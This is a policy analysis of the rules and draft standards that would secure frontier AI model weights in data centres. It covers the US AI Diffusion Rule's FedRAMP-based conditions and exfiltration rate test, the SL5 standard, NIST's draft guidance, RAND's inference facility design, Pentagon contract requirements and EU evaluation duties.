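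## The US AI Diffusion Rule: a cloud certificate made a condition for holding weights

A company with no federal customers can ignore FedRAMP. In January 2025, under the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued a rule that would have changed this for hosts abroad. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have made security modeled on FedRAMP High a condition for holding the weights of the most advanced closed models outside the United States. It came closer than FedRAMP itself or the European schemes to making a cloud certificate binding on the hosts of frontier models. But the next administration dropped the rule two days before companies had to start complying, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

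### Weights as a controlled export

Export law applies to the goods themselves, whoever the customer is. BIS created a new entry, 4E091, on its list of controlled items for the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations, unless the developer had published the weights. Sending controlled weights to another country would have required a licence, which BIS would normally have refused to a company headquartered outside the United States and 18 listed partners. The control also covered weights trained abroad on chips subject to US export rules, so it could have applied to a French developer using American chips.

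BIS used training computation as a rough proxy for a model's capability. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) put the threshold at about twice the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time, so the rule would have applied only to later ones. BIS exempted closed models less capable than the best open model, because anyone could already download one at least as capable. The conditions on any one model would therefore have been temporary. If open models trailed the frontier by nine months, the conditions would have lapsed about nine months after a model's release.

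The rule put no new limits on using a model over the internet. A Brazilian company could have sent queries to a controlled model, but it could not normally have held a copy of its weights. BIS made this distinction because someone with the weights can more easily remove a model's safeguards and can send copies anywhere instantly.

An exception to the licence requirement let companies headquartered in a listed country hold controlled weights if the facility met the security conditions in three paragraphs of the rule. The facility could be in any country except Macau and those under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia. These conditions applied "regardless of whether the facility is designated as a VEU", according to the copy of the regulation in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). A data centre in Paris therefore needed the same protection for the weights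 as one in Warsaw.

### Who needed validated status

A validated end-user (VEU) is a company that BIS has vetted in advance, so that suppliers can ship controlled chips to its data centres without a licence for each sale. The owner of the chips had to apply for this status, and any other company that operated them needed it too. Companies from listed countries could get "universal" status for data centres in many countries, while "national" status covered one country at a time.

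| Host | To get large numbers of chips | To hold controlled weights |
|---|---|---|
| French company in France | No licence, but a signed certification | No licence if the facility met the three paragraphs |
| American company in Poland | Universal status, or licences that BIS would normally grant | As above |
| Polish company in Poland | National status, or a licence within Poland's quota | A licence that BIS would normally refuse |
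| Chinese company anywhere abroad | A licence that BIS would normally refuse | A licence that BIS would normally refuse |

A company with national status was allowed about 40,000 high-end chips per country at the start of 2025, rising to about 320,000 in 2027, according to Perkins Coie's conversion from BIS's measure of processing power. Companies with universal status had no fixed limit, but could put no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the listed countries and no more than 7% in any one unlisted country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

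The rule put no further limits on a validated host running models for customers, but the host needed permission to train a controlled model outside the listed countries or for a company headquartered outside them.

Only 10 of the 27 EU member states were on the list. A Polish host could have met every security condition, gained national status and bought hundreds of thousands of chips, but BIS would still normally have refused it the weights because its headquarters were in Poland. The rule thus combined security requirements with a sovereignty requirement of its own.

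### What the host had to do

Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the export regulations set out 19 conditions for validated hosts. Only those in paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 also applied to other facilities holding weights under the exception.

Paragraph 14 required security consistent with FedRAMP High, plus nine named controls from NIST's catalogue. These include round-the-clock guards, a security operations centre and penetration tests in which testers try to get into the building. The host also needed procedures to prevent the seizure of chips, ways to detect and defeat tampering, and windowless server areas.

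Each year, an assessor recognised by FedRAMP had to attest that the host met the NIST requirements, and the attestation had to be available to BIS. The assessor had to have already completed the certification of a FedRAMP High provider. That requirement is a more specific test of competence than the "proven expertise" in the proposed EU Cloud and AI Development Act. The rule would also have made European hosts depend on assessors approved by an American programme.

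Paragraph 18 required the host to deny unescorted access to the data centre to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country. People who had worked for companies headquartered there needed additional vetting. The host also needed a programme to detect insider threats. People who could not pass the vetting could still be escorted, but paragraph 18 did not require escorts to understand the work they supervised, and escorts' lack of understanding was the weakness in Microsoft's arrangement.

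Paragraph 13 also required validated hosts to be free of ownership, control or influence linked to Macau or an embargoed country, judged by criteria that the US government uses for defence contractors. Paragraph 11 required them to monitor their own compliance, tell BIS if they failed any requirement, keep records for five years and cooperate with audits of their records and facilities.

Paragraph 15 required hosts to "generate logs and other records of usage", including the use of fine-tuning tools and other companies' software interfaces. Paragraphs 11 and 15 together set how long a validated host had to keep the logs and which authority could demand them. The EUCS draft and FedRAMP's new logging indicators leave both open. Paragraph 15 was less clear about what hosts had to record. A log of who used the service and when might satisfy the wording without showing who opened the weight files,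 although the FedRAMP High controls on audit records would have helped fill this gap. The five-year retention rule also did not expressly apply to hosts that used the exception without validated status.

BIS's power to demand logs could have conflicted with the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. If the logs contained a public authority's queries, a host that handed them to BIS would have given customer data to a foreign government, which level 2 of the Act is meant to prevent. Keeping separate logs for the weights and for customers' queries would have reduced the conflict.

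### Why the classification of the weights matters most

Paragraph 14 required a host to treat advanced model weights and proprietary techniques for training advanced models as types of information rated "high" for confidentiality, integrity and availability. These ratings come from FIPS 199, the US federal standard behind FedRAMP's former impact levels.

In the federal method, an organisation lists the types of information a system handles and rates each one, and the highest rating determines the system's baseline. FedRAMP starts with the government's information, so its assessments can leave out a commercial cluster. Under the Diffusion Rule, the presence of the weights would have brought the cluster into the assessment.

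In the running example, the copy that serves the public authority and a second copy that serves private companies would both have been high-impact, even if no customer typed anything sensitive. Ownership of the weights would not have mattered either, so the rule avoids the gap in the EUCS draft, where weights lose some protection if the host and the developer are the same company.

The classification would also have made use of existing controls without anyone rewriting them for AI. FedRAMP High has hundreds of controls, including ones for administrator rights, encryption and incident response, and an assessor would have had to check how the host applied them to the weights.

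The high integrity rating covers tampering, which RAND's security levels leave out. The availability rating is harder to justify. High availability usually requires backups at a second site, and every extra copy of the weights gives a thief another target. A developer can normally replace a lost copy with its own, so a lower availability rating would probably have been enough.

By using FedRAMP's baseline, BIS avoided having to write its own, but it also made the export rule depend on another programme's decisions. If the Diffusion Rule had survived, BIS would have had to decide whether FedRAMP's 2026 rules were still good enough to protect model weights.

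### The six-month extraction test

Paragraph 15 also set requirements specifically for controlled weights. The host had to store them on devices that no other organisation used. It had to review every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, determine how much output each one needed for its legitimate purpose, and enforce that limit. If someone could still extract the weights within six months at the permitted rate, the host could allow access only through "a narrow, well-defined API", a software interface that accepts only a few kinds of request, such as queries or fine-tuning jobs. The host also had to review this API and secure it against attempts to extract the model.

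For the terabyte in the example, the threshold works out as follows:

- Six months is about 182.5 days, or 15.8 million seconds.
- 1 trillion bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes (63 kB) per second.
- 63,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 16,000 tokens per second.

A token is the piece of text, often part of a word, that a model produces at each step. The calculation assumes that a token takes up four bytes, or about four English letters. It also assumes that the weights are uncompressed, that a thief uses the interface at its limit day and night, and that every byte of output carries a byte of stolen weights.

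The threshold is about half a megabit per second, so even a connection restricted to 1 megabit per second would need a narrow API. The rates in the next table are illustrative.

| Interface | Maximum output | Time to move 1 TB | Narrow API required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment monitoring | 10 kB per second | About 3 years | No |
| The authority's chat service (200 users at 50 tokens per second each) | 40 kB per second | About 9.5 months | No |
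| The developer's service for all customers (1 million tokens per second) | 4 MB per second | About 3 days | Yes |
| An administrator's remote session | 10 megabits per second | About 9 days | Yes |
| A link for copying backups | 10 gigabits per second | About 13 minutes | Yes |

The test would have required more changes to administration than to the chat service. A model service already accepts only a few kinds of request, so the developer would mainly have had to review and harden it. An administrator's session often allows almost any command, including one that copies files, so the host would have had to replace it with a tool for specific tasks or slow it to below the threshold. The greater effort on administration makes sense because copying a file through an administrator's session is much easier than extracting it through a chatbot's answers.

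The result depends heavily on assumptions that BIS did not specify. Developers can compress a model to about a quarter of its size, often with only a modest loss of quality. A thief would probably accept the compressed version, for which the threshold falls to about 4,000 tokens per second, and the authority's chat service would then need a narrow API too. However, a model that chooses from 100,000 possible tokens can convey only about two bytes of hidden data per token, which roughly doubles the permissible rate. A host could choose whichever assumptions suited it, and an assessor would have had little basis in the text to object.

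The test also applies to each interface separately, so someone who controlled ten interfaces, each just below the threshold, could extract the terabyte in less than three weeks. A limit on the total output of all the machines that hold the weights would have closed this gap and been easier to check.

### No access for safety evaluators

None of the 19 paragraphs requires a host or developer to let safety evaluators examine a model. The audits in paragraph 11 cover records and facilities. BIS expected slower diffusion to allow time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safety measures, but it did not require anyone to test the models.

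The security conditions would have made some evaluations harder. An evaluator who studies a model's internal workings needs its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token. If one layer produces 10,000 of these numbers per token at two bytes each, reading that layer at just over three tokens per second reaches the six-month threshold. The host would have had to build a narrow interface for this research, and no clause required it to.

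Evaluators abroad who wanted their own copy of the weights would also have needed a compliant facility. The United Kingdom was a listed country, so its AI Security Institute could have received controlled weights without a licence, but only if it stored them in a facility that met paragraphs 14, 15 and 18. This is a sensible precaution, since a thief could steal the weights from an evaluator as well as from a host, but it would have been expensive for a small testing body. Evaluators could still have tested a model by sending it queries, without needing a compliant facility.

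### Protests and a slow repeal

Perkins Coie called the controls arguably the most complex that BIS had ever issued. BIS (2025) recorded 67 public comments on the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), industry and US partners and allies protested the rule's impact.

Both groups had reason to object, because the rule limited where American cloud companies could build and put 17 EU member states in a lower category than their neighbours in the single market. Neither feature has much to do with how well a host guards weights. BIS could have dropped the chip limits and revised the list of countries while keeping the security conditions.

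On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration's BIS instead announced that it was rescinding the whole rule and told its officials not to enforce it. It promised a formal notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and a replacement rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reported.

The announcement did not remove the regulation, so the text stayed in force on paper for another 18 months. This caused confusion about older rules that BIS had rewritten as part of the Diffusion Rule, including one that required a licence to supply advanced chips to the foreign branches of Chinese companies. In May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explained that the agency was still enforcing this requirement, even though it mostly did not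 enforce the rest of the section that now contained it.

BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which states that the rule "has never been enforced". According to Morrison Foerster, BIS removed the classification for model weights but kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made chips. Hosts never had to comply with the three security paragraphs, because BIS stopped enforcement eight months before the compliance date of 15 January 2026.

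### Security conditions in later export rules

In January 2026, BIS reintroduced a few security conditions, this time for chips instead of weights. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China. The Federal Register notice requires the exporter to certify that the recipient has "demonstrated sufficient security procedures". It also requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips, but only to verify their performance.

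Pillsbury, a law firm, says the conditions include the recipient's physical security and its screening against unauthorised remote access. Exporters must also name any intended remote users in China and several other countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, an article on the summary site PolicyRisk, says the cloud restrictions also limit transfers of model weights. Such limits would control where weights may go, but would not necessarily require a host to protect them from theft.

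The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China requires "sufficient" security procedures, which are much harder to check than FedRAMP High plus nine named controls. BIS had planned that more detailed standard, with a yearly outside assessment, for US allies. It set a vaguer one for China even though it had spent years trying to limit China's access to advanced AI. This is partly because the rule protects against misuse of the chips, and the United States has little interest in securing models that Chinese companies train on them.

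The November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips when the supplier knows a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Perkins Coie calculates that the threshold for "significant" is equivalent to about 760 high-end chips. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to bring controls on remote access into line with those on shipping hardware. Hosts must investigate who their customers are and who owns them, but none of the main changes BIS announced concerns the protection of weights.

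The November rule may still make it easier to impose such protection later. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule narrows that position. A host that starts serving a restricted customer long after it received its chips may now need a licence, even if it took no part in the original sale. BIS could in principle attach security conditions to these licences, but the conditions would affect only data centres with restricted customers.

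### How binding the rule would have been

The Diffusion Rule set a stronger legal condition than FedRAMP or either European scheme, because a host abroad would have needed the required security to hold the weights at all, even without government customers. But an export rule does little to govern copies that never leave the country. An employee who took controlled weights to the developer's London office on a laptop would probably have brought them into a non-compliant facility, while keeping the same laptop in San Francisco would have broken no export condition. A thief could have targeted the copies in the United States instead. Supplement No. 10 also exempted intentional publication, so a developer could lawfully have released the weights to anyone.

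An assessor could easily have checked for windows, guards and dedicated devices. It would have found it harder to check whether a host had met its duty to follow "all best practices" in a National Security Agency guide, or to assess an output rate that the host itself judged appropriate.

The independent checks were weakest for the requirements written for AI, because the yearly attestation covered only the NIST controls. For output limits, dedicated devices, usage logs and the vetting rules, BIS would have relied mainly on validated hosts' own certifications and on its own audits. Under the exception for weights, the exporter had to ensure that the facility complied, and BIS did not have to approve the facility first. A developer in a hurry to serve European customers would have been a poor judge of whether its host was ready.

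Paragraph 19 allowed BIS to revoke a host's validated status in one country or worldwide, and to deny it chips and export licences. For a cloud company that needs new chips every year, these penalties could hurt more than losing a certificate for government work. Existing customers would also have kept a working service, at least at first, which might have made officials more willing to impose the penalties.

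BIS could impose these conditions without a new law from Congress, so its next leadership could suspend them with an announcement. A host that started building a compliant facility in January 2025 would by May have lost its legal reason to finish it. If BIS tries again, hosts may well wait to see whether the rule lasts before spending the money.

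## New security standards written for AI data centres

A government that wanted to revive the Diffusion Rule's conditions on model weights would now have more to draw on than BIS did. During 2026 a think tank, an industry task force, NIST and RAND all published work on securing AI data centres, and Congress had already told the Pentagon to put such requirements into its contracts. Only the task force has published a list of controls that a certification scheme could adopt, and that list is a preliminary draft.

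### What ordinary cloud controls miss

In February 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, published *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, which compares common security standards with how a frontier training cluster works. These standards include NIST's control catalogue SP 800-53, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 audits. FAI found that they are effective in ordinary data centres but rely on assumptions that fail in AI clusters.

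One assumption is that important traffic crosses a boundary where a firewall can inspect it. In a training cluster, the AI chips exchange enormous amounts of data over a dedicated network, and FAI found that this network has no points where anyone could inspect the traffic. SP 800-53 tells operators to monitor "key internal managed interfaces", but an assessor could confirm that a host does this without learning anything about the data passing between the chips.

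Each server also contains a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the machine, change its settings and update its firmware remotely. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) note in the NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* that the controller runs independently of the server's operating system. A host could therefore log every administrator session on the operating system and still miss an intruder who came in through the controller. FAI warns that such a break-in can spread across the whole cluster.

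Firmware, the software built into chips, network cards and other components, creates a similar blind spot. Malicious firmware can survive the usual ways of cleaning a machine, which are reinstalling the operating system and replacing the disk. Operators also have little power to demand better firmware because few companies make the components.

The most important gap for weight theft concerns checkpoints. Hardware in a large cluster fails daily or even hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson, so developers regularly save the state of the model during training so they can resume after a failure. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model. A developer that saved one every hour for three months and deleted none would have about 2,200 copies. FAI found that existing standards do not sufficiently cover who can access these files or how to protect them from tampering. The standards also lack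 common terms for events such as weight theft or checkpoint manipulation, which makes it harder to write a logging requirement that names these events.

FAI studied training centres with a single owner and a single user, so only part of this applies to the host in the running example. Serving several customers creates other risks. For instance, if the host does not properly clear a chip's memory between jobs, the next customer may be able to read the previous customer's data.

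FAI recommends starting from NIST's high-impact baseline and writing an overlay, which adds to or adapts the standard controls for a particular kind of system. An assessor who already knows the baseline would then only need to learn the differences.

### The SL5 standard

In March 2026, the industry task force that Thiergart co-leads published such an overlay, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It covers 43 controls in ten families, nearly all from SP 800-53. Each entry repeats NIST's text, then fills in some of its blanks or adds guidance. The standard is meant to protect against an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

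Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It therefore includes none of NIST's audit and logging controls and mentions logs only in passing. Later versions are to build on the Pentagon's requirements for classified cloud services, which include FedRAMP High. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into operation within six months of deciding to. A certificate would have to state whether a facility is ready for SL5 or already operates at that level.

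The standard calls for a network with no outside connections. Inside it, "weight enclaves", each confined to one building, contain the machines that work directly with the weights. The developer could not serve the public authority from such a network, because the authority sends its queries from its own offices, so the copy that the authority uses would need a different standard. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer close to automating its own AI research, whose best models may be more valuable for internal use than for sale.

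Three of the controls show how much an assessor could check.

SC-7(10), on preventing exfiltration, requires hardware that caps the flow of data out of each enclave. The cap applies to the whole enclave, whereas the Diffusion Rule treated each interface separately. An assessor could trace the cables to look for a second exit, try to send data faster than the cap allows, and measure the result. But the standard lets the developer set the cap and lists the right threshold as an open question. Applying the Diffusion Rule's six-month test to a terabyte of weights gives these limits.

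| Time a theft should take | Highest total outflow | Users or AI agents served at once, at 50 tokens per second each |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 63 kB per second | About 320 |
| 2 years | 16 kB per second | About 80 |
| 5 years | 6 kB per second | About 30 |

Eighty agents would be too few for a company that wants to automate its research. Thiergart and colleagues suggest moving systems that use a lot of data into the enclave, or removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves. Removing the reasoning would save a lot of bandwidth, but anyone who monitors it for signs of misbehaviour would have to do so inside the enclave. The cap also has two weak points. A thief who had broken into two enclaves could take half of the file from each, and larger transfers travel on encrypted disks, which a bandwidth limit cannot slow down.

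AC-3(2), on dual authorisation, helps with the disks by requiring two people to approve sensitive operations. For any operation on the weights, at least one must be a "custodian", the most thoroughly vetted of five staff grades. An assessor could ask one custodian to try an export alone and check that the system blocks it. The assessor could also compare the log of weight operations with the log of approvals and ask about any operation that lacks two names. However, the developer decides which commands count as sensitive. If it leaves out, say, restoring a backup to a new machine, one person could copy the model that way even with the control working as written.

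SR-5(2) requires the developer to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. The tests should show that the server cannot read the chip's protected memory, that the chip can prove which firmware it is running, and that it rejects unsigned firmware. All three are pass-or-fail tests that an assessor could repeat in a laboratory. The control sets no sample size. Testing a few chips may be enough to find a design flaw, which all chips of that type would share, but it is not enough to find tampering. If someone had altered 10 chips out of 10,000, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about nine times in ten. To detect tampering, the standard relies more on a separate control, physical inspection.

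A strict assessor would probably have failed the leading chips of the time on related controls. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the server's main processor, but the standard requires the AI chip to enforce it alone. Chip makers need years to change this, which is a good reason to publish requirements before anyone can meet them.

The standard's greatest weakness is that the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager decides whether a facility complies. Its appendix includes the question of whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. The developer also chooses the capability threshold above which a model needs SL5 protection, so it could exempt a model by setting the threshold high.

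### NIST's draft and its AI overlays

NIST is moving more slowly, but its publications are more likely to be written into contracts. Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, responds to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. It divides a data centre's computing environment into zones for computing, storage, access and management, then describes threats and possible solutions.

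The draft puts more emphasis on logging than the SL5 standard does. It advises operators to record users' queries and the model's responses, partly to detect people who are training a rival model on those responses. It also recommends keeping a history of who accessed data and models, and requiring human approval before a new model goes into service. It adds that some high-security centres can limit the rate of incoming and outgoing data. But the draft specifies no retention period or rate limit, so a host could not fail an assessment against it.

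Two of its recommendations also conflict. Guo and Tomlinson favour confidential computing, which would hide the public authority's case files from the host, but a host that cannot see the queries cannot log them. The developer would have to keep those logs inside the protected environment, and a certificate would have to assign it that duty. According to Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft treats security as a responsibility shared by operators, customers and model owners, but puts more emphasis on the operators.

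SP 800-239 doesn't cover the building, power and cooling, the supply chain or staff, all of which NIST plans to cover separately. The SL5 draft focuses on several of these, so the two would complement each other fairly well.

The draft is voluntary for private companies, and the final version will be too. Wiley points out that earlier NIST publications have not stayed voluntary in practice, since federal contracts and FedRAMP made SP 800-53 compulsory for many companies. The comment period ended on 25 September 2026, and the draft gives no date for a final version. Guo and Tomlinson describe the draft as groundwork for later guidelines. NIST followed the same path for scientific supercomputers, publishing an analysis in 2024 and then inviting comments on a draft overlay, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (2025). At that pace, a draft overlay for AI data centres would probably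 not appear before late 2027.

NIST also has a project called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), which tailors its catalogue of security controls to AI. FAI supports this approach but wants to extend it to cover the underlying infrastructure and the attackers who threaten it. A scheme that adopted only an overlay for AI systems could leave the management controllers and the chip network covered only by the general baseline, where FAI found the gaps.

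### RAND's stripped-down data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a facility that only runs trained models and is meant to protect them at SL5. The design removes functions to leave little for attackers to target. It splits the facility into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, devices that let data pass in one direction only. The rules for moving data between the parts are checked with formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system behaves as specified.

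RAND says operators could build such a facility today with proven technology. This seems to contradict its 2024 judgement that SL5 was not yet possible, as well as the task force's target of 2028 or 2029. The difference is probably that this facility trains no models and its software stays fixed, so it can do without many features that an AI company's research network needs. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping next, so no working example yet supports the claim.

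A design of this kind greatly restricts how a data centre operates. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), slides co-written by a RAND researcher, lists the choices behind it: intermittent availability, no networking, custom equipment, tight limits on what enters the building and as few people on site as possible. RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access make its own design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

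The public authority might be able to accept some of these constraints. Officials could submit case files in the evening and read the summaries the next morning. They would have to wait longer for new models and for repairs to a faulty one. The fixed software would help evaluators, because a test result stays valid as long as the model and its software do not change. They could test an identical copy elsewhere if that copy was also well protected.

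Comer and Young also conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre "has limited upside". If they are right, a certificate based on an overlay could raise a commercial cloud to SL3 or perhaps SL4, but a certificate for SL5 would have to specify the design of the whole facility. Assessors might prefer that, because a small, fixed system has fewer parts to examine and any change to it is easy to notice.

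### Section 1513 and the Pentagon's contracts

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, is the most direct route from such a list to a binding duty. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) orders the defence secretary to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI the department acquires. The secretary must then amend the defence procurement rules, "or take other similar action", to make contractors follow it. Lawfare expects the standards to become requirements in all relevant contracts.

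Congress applied the duty to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI under a contract with the department. The protected technology includes model weights, source code, training data and the methods used to build the system. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements must offer protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's own military and intelligence computers. That is far above FedRAMP Moderate, the level at which ChatGPT Enterprise entered federal service.

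Section 1513 could also cover the commercial copy of a model, which FedRAMP mostly leaves out. Its definition covers "all associated components involved in the development and deployment lifecycle" of an acquired system. A regulator could read that to include the master copy of the weights, wherever the developer keeps it. A developer would answer that the same section calls for narrowly tailored rules, and perhaps that the department subscribed to a service rather than acquiring an AI system.

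If the public authority in the example were the Defense Department, the developer would have a contract with it, but the host would have one only with the developer and so would fall outside the definition of a covered entity. The department could cover the host by making contractors pass the requirements on to their suppliers, as it often does with security clauses.

Progress has been slow. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI* (2026) points out that the section sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules, only for a status report to Congress, due by 16 June 2026. There is no public sign of a finished framework. The section also requires the Pentagon to build, as far as feasible, on its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the scheme for checking the security of defence contractors. CMMC started with a law for fiscal year 2020 and was not finalised until autumn 2025.

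SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026) reported in August that the department had suspended the CMMC phase due to start on 10 November, which would have greatly expanded checks by outside assessors. Self-assessments continue. According to Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps*, companies' difficulty in meeting the existing standards was probably part of the reason. By September the Pentagon was working through contractors' suggestions for reform (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). If ordinary contractors could not meet a baseline well below FedRAMP High in time, a framework close to military standards will face the same pressure for delay, though it would apply to far fewer and much richer companies.

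The same act directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states, according to Lawfare. That guidance could supply some of the content that section 1513 lacks. A bipartisan Senate bill from October 2026 would add reporting requirements for large AI contractors. But its security guidance would be voluntary (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

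### How secure are the leading developers now?

The security level that developers already meet determines how many companies a new requirement would shut out, but the public evidence on it is poor. The most specific estimate is still Thiergart's guess, from May 2025, that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on protecting research secrets, says that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. The report uses a parallel scale for protecting ideas instead of model weights, so it supports Thiergart's guess only loosely.

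Assessments of security against stronger attackers are less favourable. In 2025, TIME covered one such study in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the US policy institute IAPS, judged the centres under construction "not on track" to withstand advanced state attackers. These claims are compatible with the more favourable ones, since a company can reach SL2 and still be easy for an intelligence service to breach. None of them comes from a published audit that measures a named developer against a named level. Even a certificate with modest requirements would be useful simply because it would provide audit findings where there are now only estimates.

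Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also describe a limit to what any hosting certificate can do. A rival who learns how a developer trains its models may not need the weights, and this knowledge leaks through conversations, conference talks and documents. The researchers list 44 ways of obtaining it, and the host's assessor would see almost none of them.

### Would early standards freeze the wrong measures?

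Critics of early standards can cite version 0.1 of the SL5 standard, which requires operators to screen all outside data for hidden attacks on AI models, even though it describes reliable detection as an unsolved research problem. Its limits on traffic between buildings might prevent developers from training one model across several sites. It also bans interactive programming inside the enclaves that hold model weights, so a researcher who wanted to examine a model's internal workings would have to write, test and sign each piece of code first. If a certificate had made this version compulsory, developers might have spent heavily on screening tools that do not work and abandoned training methods that later turned out to be safe.

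The Pentagon is also likely to care about the delay. Section 1513 requires the defence secretary to weigh the cost of slowing AI development against the security benefits. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) contrast this requirement with the statement that "speed wins" in the department's January 2026 AI strategy memo. They expect the department to favour speed unless Congress insists on a rigorous analysis.

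Waiting also has drawbacks, and they are probably greater for buildings and chips, because it is hard to add electromagnetic shielding to a finished hall or a new security feature to a finished chip. IAPS argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper for operators, who are building very quickly. A facility designed in 2026 without these features may be hosting frontier models in 2030.

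The burden also differs greatly by security level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that the two lowest levels for protecting research secrets impose little operational burden, while the two highest would change how a company works and might need government help. They expect protecting weights to interfere less with productivity than protecting research secrets, as a developer can keep weights in one place. The objection is therefore strong against making SL5 compulsory now but weak against requiring SL3 for weights.

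A scheme could reduce the risk further by fixing only the requirements that are likely to go out of date slowly. One is that two people should approve any export of the weights, whatever chips the host uses. A rule that stealing the weights must take at least two years could also stay the same as models grow or shrink, if the scheme prescribed how to calculate the permitted outflow. Requirements for detection tools and chip features belong in an annex that officials can revise every year.

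### From draft to certificate

Companies that host frontier models are not legally required to follow any of these texts. Section 1513 could create such a requirement for defence contractors, but developers without defence contracts could ignore it. An export rule or a law on frontier developers would apply more widely, and either could cite the SL5 standard or a future NIST overlay.

The SL5 standard has a better scope than the cloud schemes, because it protects research secrets as well as weights, whoever owns the weights, and covers tampering as well as theft. It has no provision for outside evaluators, who would need an escort in any room with access to the weights. How to vet people who are not US citizens is still unresolved, which matters for a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

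An assessor could check much of the standard once someone other than the developer had specified the missing details on outflow, dual authorisation, chip samples and covered models, and set a retention period for logs.

Finding assessors may be harder. Few people outside government have defended a facility against a top-priority state operation, and many who have done so now work for the developers or advise them. The SL5 task force thanks senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI for their contributions. Their expertise makes the standard more realistic, but they could not credibly certify their own employers. Another RAND report outlines several ways to organise assessment, including government enforcement for high-risk developers, government authorisation of developers for federal use, and an industry consortium that certifies its members. A consortium could probably start soonest,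 but it would have to be willing to fail the companies that fund it.

Only the Pentagon's route has sanctions, where a contractor that did not meet the standard could lose its contract. But when many contractors were not ready for CMMC, the department postponed the outside checks.

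## Evaluation access: what the AI Act and US arrangements require, and of whom

None of the cloud schemes, export rules and draft standards described so far requires anyone to let outsiders test a model for dangerous capabilities. In the EU, the AI Act places that duty on the developer, while in the United States most access is voluntary. A host that is a separate company has no duty to evaluators under either system, unless it has agreed to help them in its contract with the developer.

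### What the developer owes in the EU

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, those capable enough to do serious harm across the EU market. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The provider of a frontier model is normally its developer. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also report serious incidents and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

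In the running example, Article 55 makes the developer responsible for locks, guards and server rooms that belong to the host. It gives the developer no power over the host, so the developer has to obtain the protection by contract. If the host's guards let a thief in, the Commission can pursue the developer, which can then sue the host.

Article 55 doesn't say who must carry out the evaluation, so a developer could do all the testing itself. The duty to involve outsiders comes from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which developers can sign and then use to demonstrate compliance until a European standard replaces it. The Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed. The rest must show compliance by other adequate means.

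Signatories choose which attackers they intend to withstand and then adopt security measures to match, as summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). An assessor can then check whether the measures are strong enough to stop those attackers. But a developer that aims to stop only unsophisticated attackers can meet that aim with modest security.

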